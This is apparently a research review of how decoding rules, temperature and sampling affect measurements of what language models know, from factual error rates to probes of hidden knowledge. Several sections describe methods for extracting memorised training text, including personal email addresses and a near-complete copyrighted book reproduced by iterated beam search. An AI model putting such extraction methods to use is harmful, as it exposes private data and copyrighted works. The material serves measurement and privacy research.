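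The largest model still had an error rate of 21% with greedy decoding. In one greedy text, it attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman, who writes similar books. Nicholas Sparks wrote it. Mistakes like this come from the model's probabilities, so they can occur even without random sampling.

Lee and colleagues designed factual-nucleus sampling, the remaining rule in the table, to keep most of greedy decoding's accuracy with less repetition. They reasoned that randomness does more harm late in a sentence. The words "Samuel Witwer's father is" cannot be false yet, but the next few words can make the sentence false. Their rule therefore shrinks the nucleus as the sentence goes on. For the t-th token of a sentence, the threshold is

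pₜ = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1)),

where p is the starting threshold, λ is the rate of decay and ω is a floor. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the threshold is 0.9 for the first token, 0.81 for the second and 0.73 for the third, and it reaches the floor at the twelfth. It returns to 0.9 when a new sentence begins. With these settings, the 1.3-billion-parameter model made almost as few errors as under greedy decoding and repeated itself much less often.

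Training the model further reduced errors more than changing the sampling rule did. Lee and colleagues trained the 530-billion-parameter model further on Wikipedia. They put the article's title in front of each sentence and counted only the second half of the sentence in the training objective. Under the same nucleus sampling, the model's error rate fell from 33.3% to 18.3%, which was lower than the original model's error rate under greedy decoding.

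### Short answers from recent models

The decoding rule matters much less in recent tests with short answers. Pan and colleagues ran all 1,094 ElephantBench questions on four open-weight models at temperatures of 0 and 1, with all other settings fixed.

| Model | Complete recall, T = 0 | Complete recall, T = 1 | Failed recall, T = 0 | Failed recall, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15.8% | 16.0% | 26.7% | 27.8% |
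| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.9% | 20.7% | 22.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.5% | 22.7% | 23.0% | 24.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.3% | 11.8% | 30.4% | 29.5% |

Complete recall changed by at most 0.46 percentage points, or five questions. Partial and failed recall changed by up to about 1.5 points, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. By comparison, turning on reasoning raised GPT-OSS-120B's complete recall by 12.9 points.

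Tests that supply a document give similar results, although they measure reading as well as memory. Tighidet and colleagues compared temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 on 1,200 questions about Wikipedia excerpts. Accuracy changed by less than one point for both models, from 69.7% to 68.8% for OLMo-3-7B and from 91.7% to 91.0% for Qwen3.5-27B. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), a temperature of zero gave the highest accuracy in 60% of the 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. With documents of about 32,000 tokens, the median gap between the best and worst temperature was around two points, while the gap between the best and worst model was more than 70 points.

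Weaker models can still be sensitive to temperature. Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested four older models with about 7 billion parameters each on health questions with supplied context. They broke each response into simple factual statements and scored its similarity to a reference answer from 0 to 1. The score of Falcon-7B, the weakest of the four at temperature 0, fell from 0.60 to 0.47 as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. The other three models' scores changed by less than 0.02.

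Length probably explains part of the contrast with the 2022 results. "Barack Obama was born in 1961" becomes false if a single token changes, and a long text contains many such tokens. If a model gives each correct factual token a probability of 0.95, it gets twenty in a row right only 36% of the time. At 0.99 per token, it does so 82% of the time. La Rosa's temperature tests also suggest that length matters. The six fragile models lost accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where a typical response had 398 tokens, but only two of them lost much accuracy on school mathematics problems, where a typical response had 212.

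Recent models also have more concentrated distributions, as the drop in branching factor after chat training showed, so sampling often picks the same token as greedy decoding. The grading is also more lenient, because a judge that accepts any wording does not penalise rephrasing. None of these experiments varied length, training and grading separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

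A steady average is limited support for the reliability view, because the view concerns individual facts. If a model had a 50% chance of answering each of 1,094 questions correctly, its total score would typically vary by only about 1.5 percentage points from run to run, yet about half of the questions would switch between right and wrong. Pan and colleagues compared results question by question, but their statistical test detects whether gains outnumber losses, so it would miss large but roughly equal numbers of each.

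### The temperature at which a fact breaks

Fastowski and colleagues measured stability separately for each fact. For each of five chat models, they collected questions that the model answered correctly at temperature zero, 1,000 from each of three question sets. They then asked each question ten times at every temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, in steps of 0.2. A fact's breaking temperature is the lowest temperature at which fewer than half of the ten answers are correct.

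They combined this temperature, t, with the model's initial uncertainty, H, which is the entropy of its token probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1:

f = (1 − H)(t + 1) − H / (t + 1), score = (f + 1) / (f + 2).

A fact with H = 0.1 that breaks at a temperature of 1 has f = 1.75 and a score of 0.73. Facts that had not broken by a temperature of 2.0 scored 1. The average score ranged from 0.76 for Llama-3.2-3B to 0.94 for Qwen-2.5-14B. Answers that were numbers or places tended to last longest, and people's names broke soonest. Fastowski and colleagues suggest that names break sooner because they usually take more tokens, which gives sampling more chances to go wrong.

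Accuracy fell with temperature for every model, in some cases by more than 60%. This is compatible with the ElephantBench result because the two experiments tested different things. Fastowski and colleagues started only with correct answers, so accuracy could fall but not rise, and they tested temperatures up to 2. In ordinary use, sampling can also pick a correct answer that greedy decoding would have missed.

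The breaking temperature also depends on something other than how strongly the model favours the fact. Suppose the correct answer is one token with a probability of 0.9, and n wrong tokens share the remaining 0.1 equally. The correct answer drops below 50% at a temperature of

1 + ln 9 / ln n.

Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 90% at a temperature of 1 and splits the rest equally among the wrong tokens. With ten wrong tokens, the correct token falls to 50% at a temperature of 1.95. With a thousand, it falls to 50% at 1.32, and with only one, it stays above 50% at any temperature. The model gives the correct token the same 90% in all three cases at a temperature of 1, where Fastowski and colleagues say the distribution reflects the model's "true knowledge representation". Results at or below a temperature of 1 are therefore better evidence for the reliability view than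 results above it, which partly reflect the number of wrong answers available.

### Agreement as a sign of knowledge

Questions outside a benchmark usually have no answer key, so several methods sample the model repeatedly and treat agreement among the samples as a sign that it knows the answer.

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, takes the most common final answer. In the toy model, if each continuation counts as a separate answer, a large vote would choose B B1 and almost never the true answer, C C1. Voting strengthens whichever answer is already ahead. If a model is right 60% of the time and the rest of its samples agree on one wrong answer, a vote of 11 samples is right 75% of the time and a vote of 101 about 98%. With a model that is right only 40% of the time, a vote of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time.

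SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks a response against other samples from the same prompt. According to *CausalGaze* (2026), it is based on the intuition that a model's samples will be similar and factually consistent if the model has the relevant knowledge. For example, if a generated biography gives a birth year of 1951, further samples with the same year support it, but if they give 1948, 1955 and 1962, the model probably made the date up. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) lists several ways to compare the texts, including shared word sequences, a learned measure of similarity, and questions about each text. The method needs only the text, so it also works with commercial models whose token probabilities aren't available.

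Two samples can differ in wording but agree on the fact, which makes them hard to compare as text. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, therefore groups samples by meaning. Two answers typically go into the same group if a second model classifies each as implying the other. The entropy formula is the same as for tokens, but it uses the share of samples with each meaning instead of token probabilities. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats.

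Suppose ten samples answer the question of where a scientist was born, and no two have the same wording. Six mean Vienna, three mean Graz and one means Prague. Treating each wording as a separate answer gives ten shares of 0.1 and an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the highest value possible with ten samples. Grouping by meaning gives

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

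An entropy of 0.90 corresponds to about 2.5 equally likely answers, compared with ten for the wordings. The model's uncertainty about the answer is much smaller than the variety of its sentences suggests. If all ten sentences had given Vienna as the answer, the entropy by meaning would have been zero, while the entropy by wording would still have been 2.30.

The number would be 0.90 whether the scientist was born in Vienna, Graz or Prague, so it does not show which answer is correct. Ten samples also give only a rough estimate, since an observed share of 60% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Even so, *Self-Attention as Transport* reports that semantic entropy detects false answers well across tasks. The method suits errors that a model makes up afresh each time, because the resulting answers rarely agree.

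### Errors that repeat

A model can also make the same mistake every time. If all ten samples give the same false answer, their semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be for a true answer, and majority voting selects it.

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can make confident errors even on facts it seems to know. They began with questions that a model had answered correctly all six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. When they placed each question in a slightly different prompt, some of the answers became wrong. In one version of the prompt, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, Alice asks Bob the questions in a test that he only needs to pass.

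Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between the two most probable tokens, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. These percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't show how common confident mistakes are in ordinary use.

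Chat training seemed to make the problem worse. With the child prompt, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. For the chat version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. The confident errors were not random noise either. On one question set, the questions that the base model got confidently wrong under the two prompts had an overlap of 28%, compared with 5% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size. (The overlap is the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in either.)

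This result is awkward for the reliability view because these models had already passed a strict test of reliability. Six correct answers to one prompt did not guarantee a correct answer to the next prompt. Changing the seed disturbs a model only mildly compared with changing the prompt, and users vary their prompts all the time.

Simhi and colleagues set aside cases in which a model gives the same wrong answer to the original question too. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies such errors, which a model repeats across many samples. They were at least as frequent in larger models as in smaller ones, and four common methods of detecting errors all had clear weaknesses on them. As models improve, agreement among samples may therefore become less informative about the errors that remain.

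Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that knowledge has to be true, so a false date that a model repeats ten times is a stable error, not knowledge. On a benchmark with an answer key, a fact counts as known only if the model's answer is both correct and stable. Repeated errors do weaken the case for using agreement among samples in place of the key. Disagreement is still good evidence that a model does not reliably know something, but agreement is much weaker evidence that it does.

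Defenders can also make the test harder by varying the prompt as well as the seed, and the strictest definitions require success on every phrasing of a question. They can also compare models. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) proposes voting and entropy over answers from several different models, since the others may disagree with one model's habitual error. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports better detection with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, when it also uses a second model. Neither method helps much with errors that the models share. The 25 chat models that kept comparing time to a river or a weaver suggest that shared habits are common.

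The view also needs a threshold, and researchers choose different ones. Fastowski and colleagues require at least half of ten samples to be correct, and Simhi and colleagues require six out of six. Under either rule, a model that names the right birthplace in 40% of its samples counts as not knowing it, just like a model that never names it, even though guessing cities at random would almost never reach 40%.

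## The view that knowledge lies in the whole distribution of continuations

Some researchers use the probability itself, so they do not need to choose a threshold. They view each continuation as one draw from a distribution and think one draw reveals little about the rest. They therefore judge what a model has learned by the probabilities of all the continuations it could produce, including those that nobody has seen.

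Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) argue in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* that a single greedy answer can miss information that repeated sampling reveals, even in models trained to forget that information. A greedy answer is a point estimate, one value that stands in for a whole distribution. Most tests take only one greedy answer to each question, although most deployed systems sample.

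The best evidence for this view comes from memorised text. If a passage was in the training data, researchers know how it continues and can compute the probability the model gives that continuation. A model is also very unlikely to reproduce a long passage by chance.

### Reciting a training text

In the standard test, called discoverable extraction, researchers take 100 tokens of a training text and give the model the first 50 as the prefix. The model then generates 50 tokens by greedy decoding, and the passage counts as extracted only if all 50 match the original.

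Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, argued that this yes-or-no result is unreliable, because real users sample and can try more than once. They measure the extraction probability instead, which is the probability p that a given prefix and decoding rule yield the exact next passage. By the formula for repeated draws, a passage is extractable within n draws at a confidence level c if

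n ≥ log(1−c) / log(1−p).

(Hayes and colleagues use the letter p for the confidence level, and so call this (n, p)-discoverable extraction.)

One of their examples shows how much a greedy test can miss. Given a 50-token prefix from its training data, Pythia-12B matched the original continuation for 36 tokens under greedy decoding. The true 37th token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding chose a different one, and the text never returned to the original. The standard test counts this as a failure to reproduce the passage. Under top-k sampling with k = 40, however, the model produces the full 50-token continuation with a probability of 16.2%. Each of the last 13 tokens ranks first once the true 37th token is in place, so greedy decoding missed a perfect match because of one token. The original continuation was also more probable as a whole than the greedy text, just as B B1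 was more probable than A A1 in the toy model.

With p = 0.162, the passage takes an average of 1/0.162, or about 6, draws to appear. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 17 draws (log 0.05 / log 0.838 = 16.95). A single draw would miss it 84% of the time.

Teacher forcing gives the probability in one pass, without these draws. The researchers apply the decoding rule to the model's distribution at each position and multiply the 50 resulting probabilities of the true tokens. This takes no more computation than the greedy test. Hayes and colleagues checked the method by drawing 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies matched the calculated probabilities.

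They also tested 10,000 passages from the emails of the energy company Enron, which are in Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia-2.8B, while top-k sampling could extract up to 9.04% given enough draws. For Pythia-12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Greedy decoding and repeated sampling also ranked two models differently. Greedy decoding extracted more from Pythia-1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same data, but with repeated sampling GPT-Neo had the higher rate at every number of draws.

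Other models gave similar results. *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Tiwari and Suh, 2024) compared greedy decoding with several kinds of sampling on Meta's Llama and OPT models. In all but one case, sampling extracted more passages than greedy decoding after about 3 to 20 draws per passage.

Greedy decoding can also overstate how much memorised text a user will see. Hayes and colleagues needed about 170 draws to match the greedy rate for Pythia-2.8B with 99.9% confidence for each passage. A greedy test can therefore overestimate or underestimate the amount of memorised text that appears in ordinary use.

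### Memorised books

Averages over many texts can hide as much as single continuations do. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured extraction probabilities in 200 books with 14 models. They moved a 100-token window through each book from start to end, ten characters at a time, and split each window into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token continuation. *The Great Gatsby* alone gave about 27,000 windows.

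They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1% under top-k sampling with k = 40. This threshold is demanding for 50 tokens in a row, since it requires a typical (geometric mean) probability of 87% per token. For comparison, GPT-2 Large gave human text a typical token probability of 8%, or about 10⁻⁵⁵ over 50 tokens.

All the books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta used in training its Llama models. Llama 3.1 70B passed the threshold on only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from the collection. The results varied greatly from book to book. The table gives the share of each book's text that lies inside at least one continuation with the stated probability or higher.

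| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia-12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
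| Pythia-12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 96% of the *Harry Potter* book and nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. Most models had memorised almost nothing of most books. Cooper and colleagues picked only half of the 200 books at random and chose many of the others for their popularity, so the sample probably overstates how often a model memorises a book.

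Every window behind these figures begins with 50 tokens of the true text, so the figures do not show that a model can recite a book from start to finish. To test whether one can, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening characters of the *Harry Potter* book, "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search with a width of 8 to generate 50 tokens at a time and fed the model's own output back to it as the next prompt. The model tended to end the text after each chapter, so their program inserted the next chapter number, but it supplied nothing else from the book. This produced a nearly complete copy of all 304 pages, with a similarity of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match.

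Beam search often gives dull or empty text, but here it produced text close to the book's. Cooper and colleagues, who describe the book as an extreme case, had chosen it because its teacher-forced extraction probabilities were so high. Those probabilities were therefore a correct indication of what the model could write.

### Text that a model has never seen

Under plain sampling, every possible passage has some probability, including passages from novels that nobody has written. If a nonzero probability were enough for knowledge, every model would know every possible passage. Supporters of the distribution view therefore need to show that a passage's probability is higher than it would be if the model lacked the knowledge. This requires a negative control, which is the same test run in a case where the model cannot have the knowledge.

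Cooper and colleagues ran two for their book study. In one, they tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Only four small areas of the book passed the 0.1% threshold, even with prefixes of up to 800 tokens. These areas contained widely copied quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which were very likely in Phi 4's training data from other sources.

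For the other control, they tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models were trained. In *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the book they report in most detail, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations passed the threshold. No other passage reached a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. With the longer prefixes, only one of about 62,000 passages reached 10⁻¹⁶, 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold. Luck is therefore a very poor explanation for the passages that passed in the older books, and the threshold almost certainly leaves out some memorised text.

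This argument depends on the length of the passages. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 2 32B 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data and 5,000 from articles written later. When the continuation was 10 tokens long, greedy decoding reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the later ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent successes could have come from ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a passage that turned out to have been in the training data after all. Answers to factual questions are usually shorter than 10 tokens, so chance matches are a more serious problem with them.

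Cooper and colleagues also used negative controls to set the threshold. They paired each of four older books with a recent one by the same author, such as *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They removed the recent book's quotations of text the model could have seen before, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". They then used the highest probability of any remaining passage as the threshold for the older book. For Llama 3.1 70B, these thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹.

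By this standard, the model had memorised almost none of *Killer Instinct*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Almost none of the less probable memorised passages would ever appear in a sample. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ needs about 3 × 10²¹ draws for a 95% chance of appearing, which at a thousand draws per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore distinguish memorised text from extractable text, which must also be very likely to appear within a realistic number of draws. With a limit of 100,000 draws, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was extractable word for word.

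The gap between 68.5% and 12.3% strongly supports the idea that samples reveal only part of what a model has learned, but it relies on a broad sense of "memorised". A probability of 10⁻²¹ over 50 tokens means a typical token probability of 0.38. A model at that level predicts each next word of the book unusually well given the true text before it, but has almost no chance of generating the whole passage. Each threshold also depends on a single comparison book, so the method's false positive rate is unknown. The evidence is stronger well above the thresholds, and 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* was still at least five orders of magnitude above its threshold.

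A passage that falls below the threshold may still be in the model. Cooper and colleagues point out that the test limits only false positives, not false negatives, since another prompt or decoding rule might produce the passage.

### Nearly the same words

If a model reproduces a page of a novel perfectly except for one dash, an exact-match test counts it as a failure. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) extended the method to near-verbatim text, which they define as text within a few token edits of the original. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token.

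They illustrate this with a prefix from *The Great Gatsby* and three continuations by Llama 1 13B. The greedy continuation has a probability of 0.1477 but differs slightly from the book. The exact text has a probability of 0.1431, and a third continuation, also slightly different, has 0.0671. All three are recognisably the same passage, so their probabilities add up:

0.1477 + 0.1431 + 0.0671 = 0.3579.

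The standard test labels this passage "not extracted", and its exact-match probability is one in seven. Counting just these three versions raises the probability to more than one in three.

The total probability would include every other near match. Replacing up to two of 50 tokens, with a vocabulary of 32,000, gives more than a trillion possible texts, far too many to score by teacher forcing. Sampling is possible but slow. If the total is around 0.001, a reliable estimate takes about 100,000 draws per passage.

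Cooper and colleagues instead modified beam search to use the probabilities of top-k sampling, with k = 40 and a beam width of 20. At the last step, their program keeps all the extensions, up to 800 complete continuations with their exact probabilities, and adds up the probabilities of those within five edits of the original. The sum is a lower bound because the search may miss some near matches. For the *Gatsby* passage, it is 0.716, about five times the probability of the exact text. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

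Beam search works because memorised continuations stay close to the region it explores. A token that does not rank first has a probability of at most 0.5, and 0.5¹⁰ is slightly less than 0.001. A 50-token continuation with a total probability of at least 0.001 can therefore include at most nine such tokens.

For OLMo 2 32B and 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, the four ways of counting gave these rates:

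| Decoding | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% under top-k | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The rates for articles written after the training cutoff stayed near zero, so the looser definition had not simply let in predictable text.

The largest gains came from passages that exact matching missed entirely. With Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* passed the threshold only when near matches counted. Of these, 1,289 had an exact-match probability of zero, because top-k sampling rules out a passage if any of its tokens falls outside the top 40. In one case the only difference was a space after a dash, and the near matches had a combined probability of 0.777.

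### A different distribution for every prompt

An extraction probability depends on the model, the decoding rule and the prompt. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. The weights were the same in both tests, so the lower figure badly understated what the model had memorised.

Tiwari and Suh found that longer prefixes extracted more text on average, but that 33% to 42% of individual passages were easier to extract with shorter prefixes. Similarly, about 31% of passages were easier to extract from smaller models.

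Unrelated text before a prompt can also change the probability of a continuation. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities that three chat models gave 50,000 web passages, first with the prefix alone and then with either the most or the least relevant document from a collection of about 68,000 placed before it. Passages with a high probability mostly stayed above the threshold for counting as extractable with either document. Those near the threshold often crossed it, usually downwards, though some became extractable only with the added document. The added text had less effect as the prefix grew from 32 to 128 tokens.

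For strongly memorised text, the result hardly depends on the surrounding text, which is reassuring. For less strongly memorised text, the phrase "the whole distribution" is misleading, because researchers measure the distribution for one prompt and every other prompt has its own.

### From wording to facts

A model can reproduce a sentence without being able to use the fact in it. In *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, Huang, Shao and Chang (2022) tested GPT-Neo, an open model from 2021, on 3,238 email addresses from its training data. Given the 200 tokens that came before an address in the original email, the largest version completed 285 addresses correctly, or 8.8%. Given a prompt such as "the email address of" followed by the owner's name, it got one right. A prompt that imitated the header of a forwarded email raised this to 40, but nearly all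 of those addresses followed standard patterns that could be guessed from the name. The model had memorised many addresses along with the text around them, but had not linked them to their owners in a way that let it answer a direct question.

In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) distinguish verbatim memorisation, which reproduces the exact words, from factual memorisation, which carries the content over to new wording. They trained models on news articles, blog posts and other documents about invented events, then asked questions about those events. Models often learn facts without memorising any document that contains them, and the conditions that favour one kind of memorisation may not favour the other. When invented documents made up half or all of the training text, the models seemed to memorise the words without getting better at using the facts. When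 they made up 5%, the models' answers improved, least after training on structured lists of the facts and more after training on varied documents.

A high probability may also reflect the wording more than the content. *Hubble* (2025) took pairs of sentences with the same meaning and inserted one of each pair into models' training data. The models preferred the inserted wording after as few as four copies. Both sentences express the same fact, so a difference in their probabilities cannot reflect how well the model knows it.

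A measure of a fact's probability has to include all its wordings, and leaving some out can reverse a test result. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how different names for one thing, such as "computer" and "PC", split its probability between them. Suppose a model gives "phone" a probability of 0.30, "computer" 0.25 and "PC" 0.20. In a multiple-choice test that lists only "phone" and "computer", "phone" wins, although "computer" and "PC" together have a probability of 0.45. Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by adjusting each option's score for how likely the option is in that kind of task to begin with.

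*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) states that competing wordings cannot change which option ranks first if all the unlisted texts together have less probability than the gap between the top two options. With options at 0.60 and 0.30, the gap is 0.30 and only 0.10 remains for other texts, so the first option stays ahead. The computer example does not meet this condition, because the gap is 0.05 and the unlisted texts have 0.45.

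The near-verbatim method does not solve the problem for longer answers, because it measures distance in tokens rather than meaning. "The treaty dates from 1648" and "the treaty dates from 1684" may differ by one token, while two correct accounts of the treaty may share hardly any. A rule that allows five edits would accept the wrong date and reject a good paraphrase. Tiwari and Suh tested names four tokens long under top-k sampling and found that 85% to 95% of the names were no easier to extract when they allowed one or two wrong tokens. They suggest measuring closeness in meaning instead.

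That usually requires drawing samples and grading them, which is far less sensitive than teacher forcing. Scholten and colleagues use a standard statistical bound to show what a sample can rule out. If none of n draws contains a fact, then with 95% confidence its probability is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The bound is about 3% for 100 draws and about 0.003% for 100,000. Researchers can measure the probability of an exact passage down to 10⁻²⁷, but a fact with a total probability of one in a million has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 draws.

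The probability of an answer also varies with the wording of the question. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) tests the same facts using different names for the same person or thing, and finds that access to a fact depends on which name the question uses. Even a perfect sum over all possible answers would therefore measure how readily a model gives the fact in reply to one question, and the same fact could have a much higher probability under another name.

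## The view that models know facts they do not write

A model might contain a fact and still give it so little probability that it never appears in a sample. Researchers who hold this view look for the fact in the model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading the prompt and producing the next-token probabilities. The model computes these numbers in a series of layers and uses only the last layer's numbers to set the probabilities, so earlier layers could hold information that never affects the text.

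Several papers report evidence that models know facts they do not write. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) gave models each yes-no question twice, once answered "Yes" and once "No". Without using the correct answers, they trained a probe to give the two versions probabilities of being true that added up to 1 and were not both near 0.5. The probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs. When a prompt full of wrong answers cut one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, the probe's accuracy on that model stayed above 80%. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on labelled true and false statements and tested them on new topics. Average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the model, while asking one of the models directly did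 little better than chance. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer.

### A definition of hidden knowledge

A probe that labels single statements may only detect how uncertain the model is, and someone can recognize a wrong answer without knowing the right one. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines knowledge as the ability to rank the possible answers to one question.

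They start with a set A of correct answers, which are different wordings of the true one, and a set W of plausible wrong answers of the same type. For a question about a capital, W contains other cities. A scoring method S gives every answer a number. Under that method, the model's knowledge of the fact is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

K = (number of pairs with S(a) > S(w)) / (number of pairs),

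where each pair has one answer a from A and one answer w from W. The full definition averages this share over every phrasing of the question. A second measure, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise.

K depends on the scoring method, and Gekhman and colleagues compare two kinds. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, while internal scores can use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

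Gekhman and colleagues tested three external scores. The first was the probability of the answer given the question, computed by teacher forcing. The second was the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which avoids penalizing long answers for their length. For the third, called P(True), they showed the model the question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and measured the probability of a "correct" verdict. Their internal score was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation in one layer by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer is correct.

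### The Volvo B58

One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct | Probability | Per-token probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
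| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. By probability, "Volvo" scores above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores lowest of all, so K is 3/8. By per-token probability, "Volvo" also scores below "BMW Group", so K is 2/8. Under P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores above three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", which does not count as a win. "Volvo" scores above only "BMW engines" and "Stellantis", so K is 5/8. The probe scores both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so K is 1.

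The probe has some weaknesses despite its perfect score. It gave every answer less than 0.5, so it would have rejected both correct answers if used as a yes-or-no test. "Volvo" scored only 0.015 higher than "BMW Group", and K doesn't take the size of the difference into account.

### A thousand samples per question

The full study covered about 1,700 questions for each of three open chat models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. Gekhman and colleagues chose these because they have a single right answer that is hard to guess. For each question, they took one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at a temperature of 1. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, marked each answer against the known one. For the 64% of questions where the known answer had not appeared in its exact wording, they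 added it to the set of answers.

They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly under greedy decoding, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one that the model gave at a temperature of 2. Without this pairing, the right answers would mostly come from questions the model knows and the wrong answers from questions it doesn't. The probe might then learn to tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, which would not help it rank two answers to the same question.

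The probe gave a higher average K than any external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its relative lead over the best external score averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. A K of 0.7 against 0.5, for example, is a 40% lead. These figures leave out the roughly 8% of questions for which every sample was correct. Including those questions, with a K of 1 under every score, would make the relative lead somewhat smaller.

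P(True) was the best external score every time, and it did especially well for Llama. Much of what the probe found in Llama was missing from the model's answers but appeared when the researchers asked it about a proposed answer. Some knowledge that seems hidden when you only sample answers can therefore still be detected in the output probabilities.

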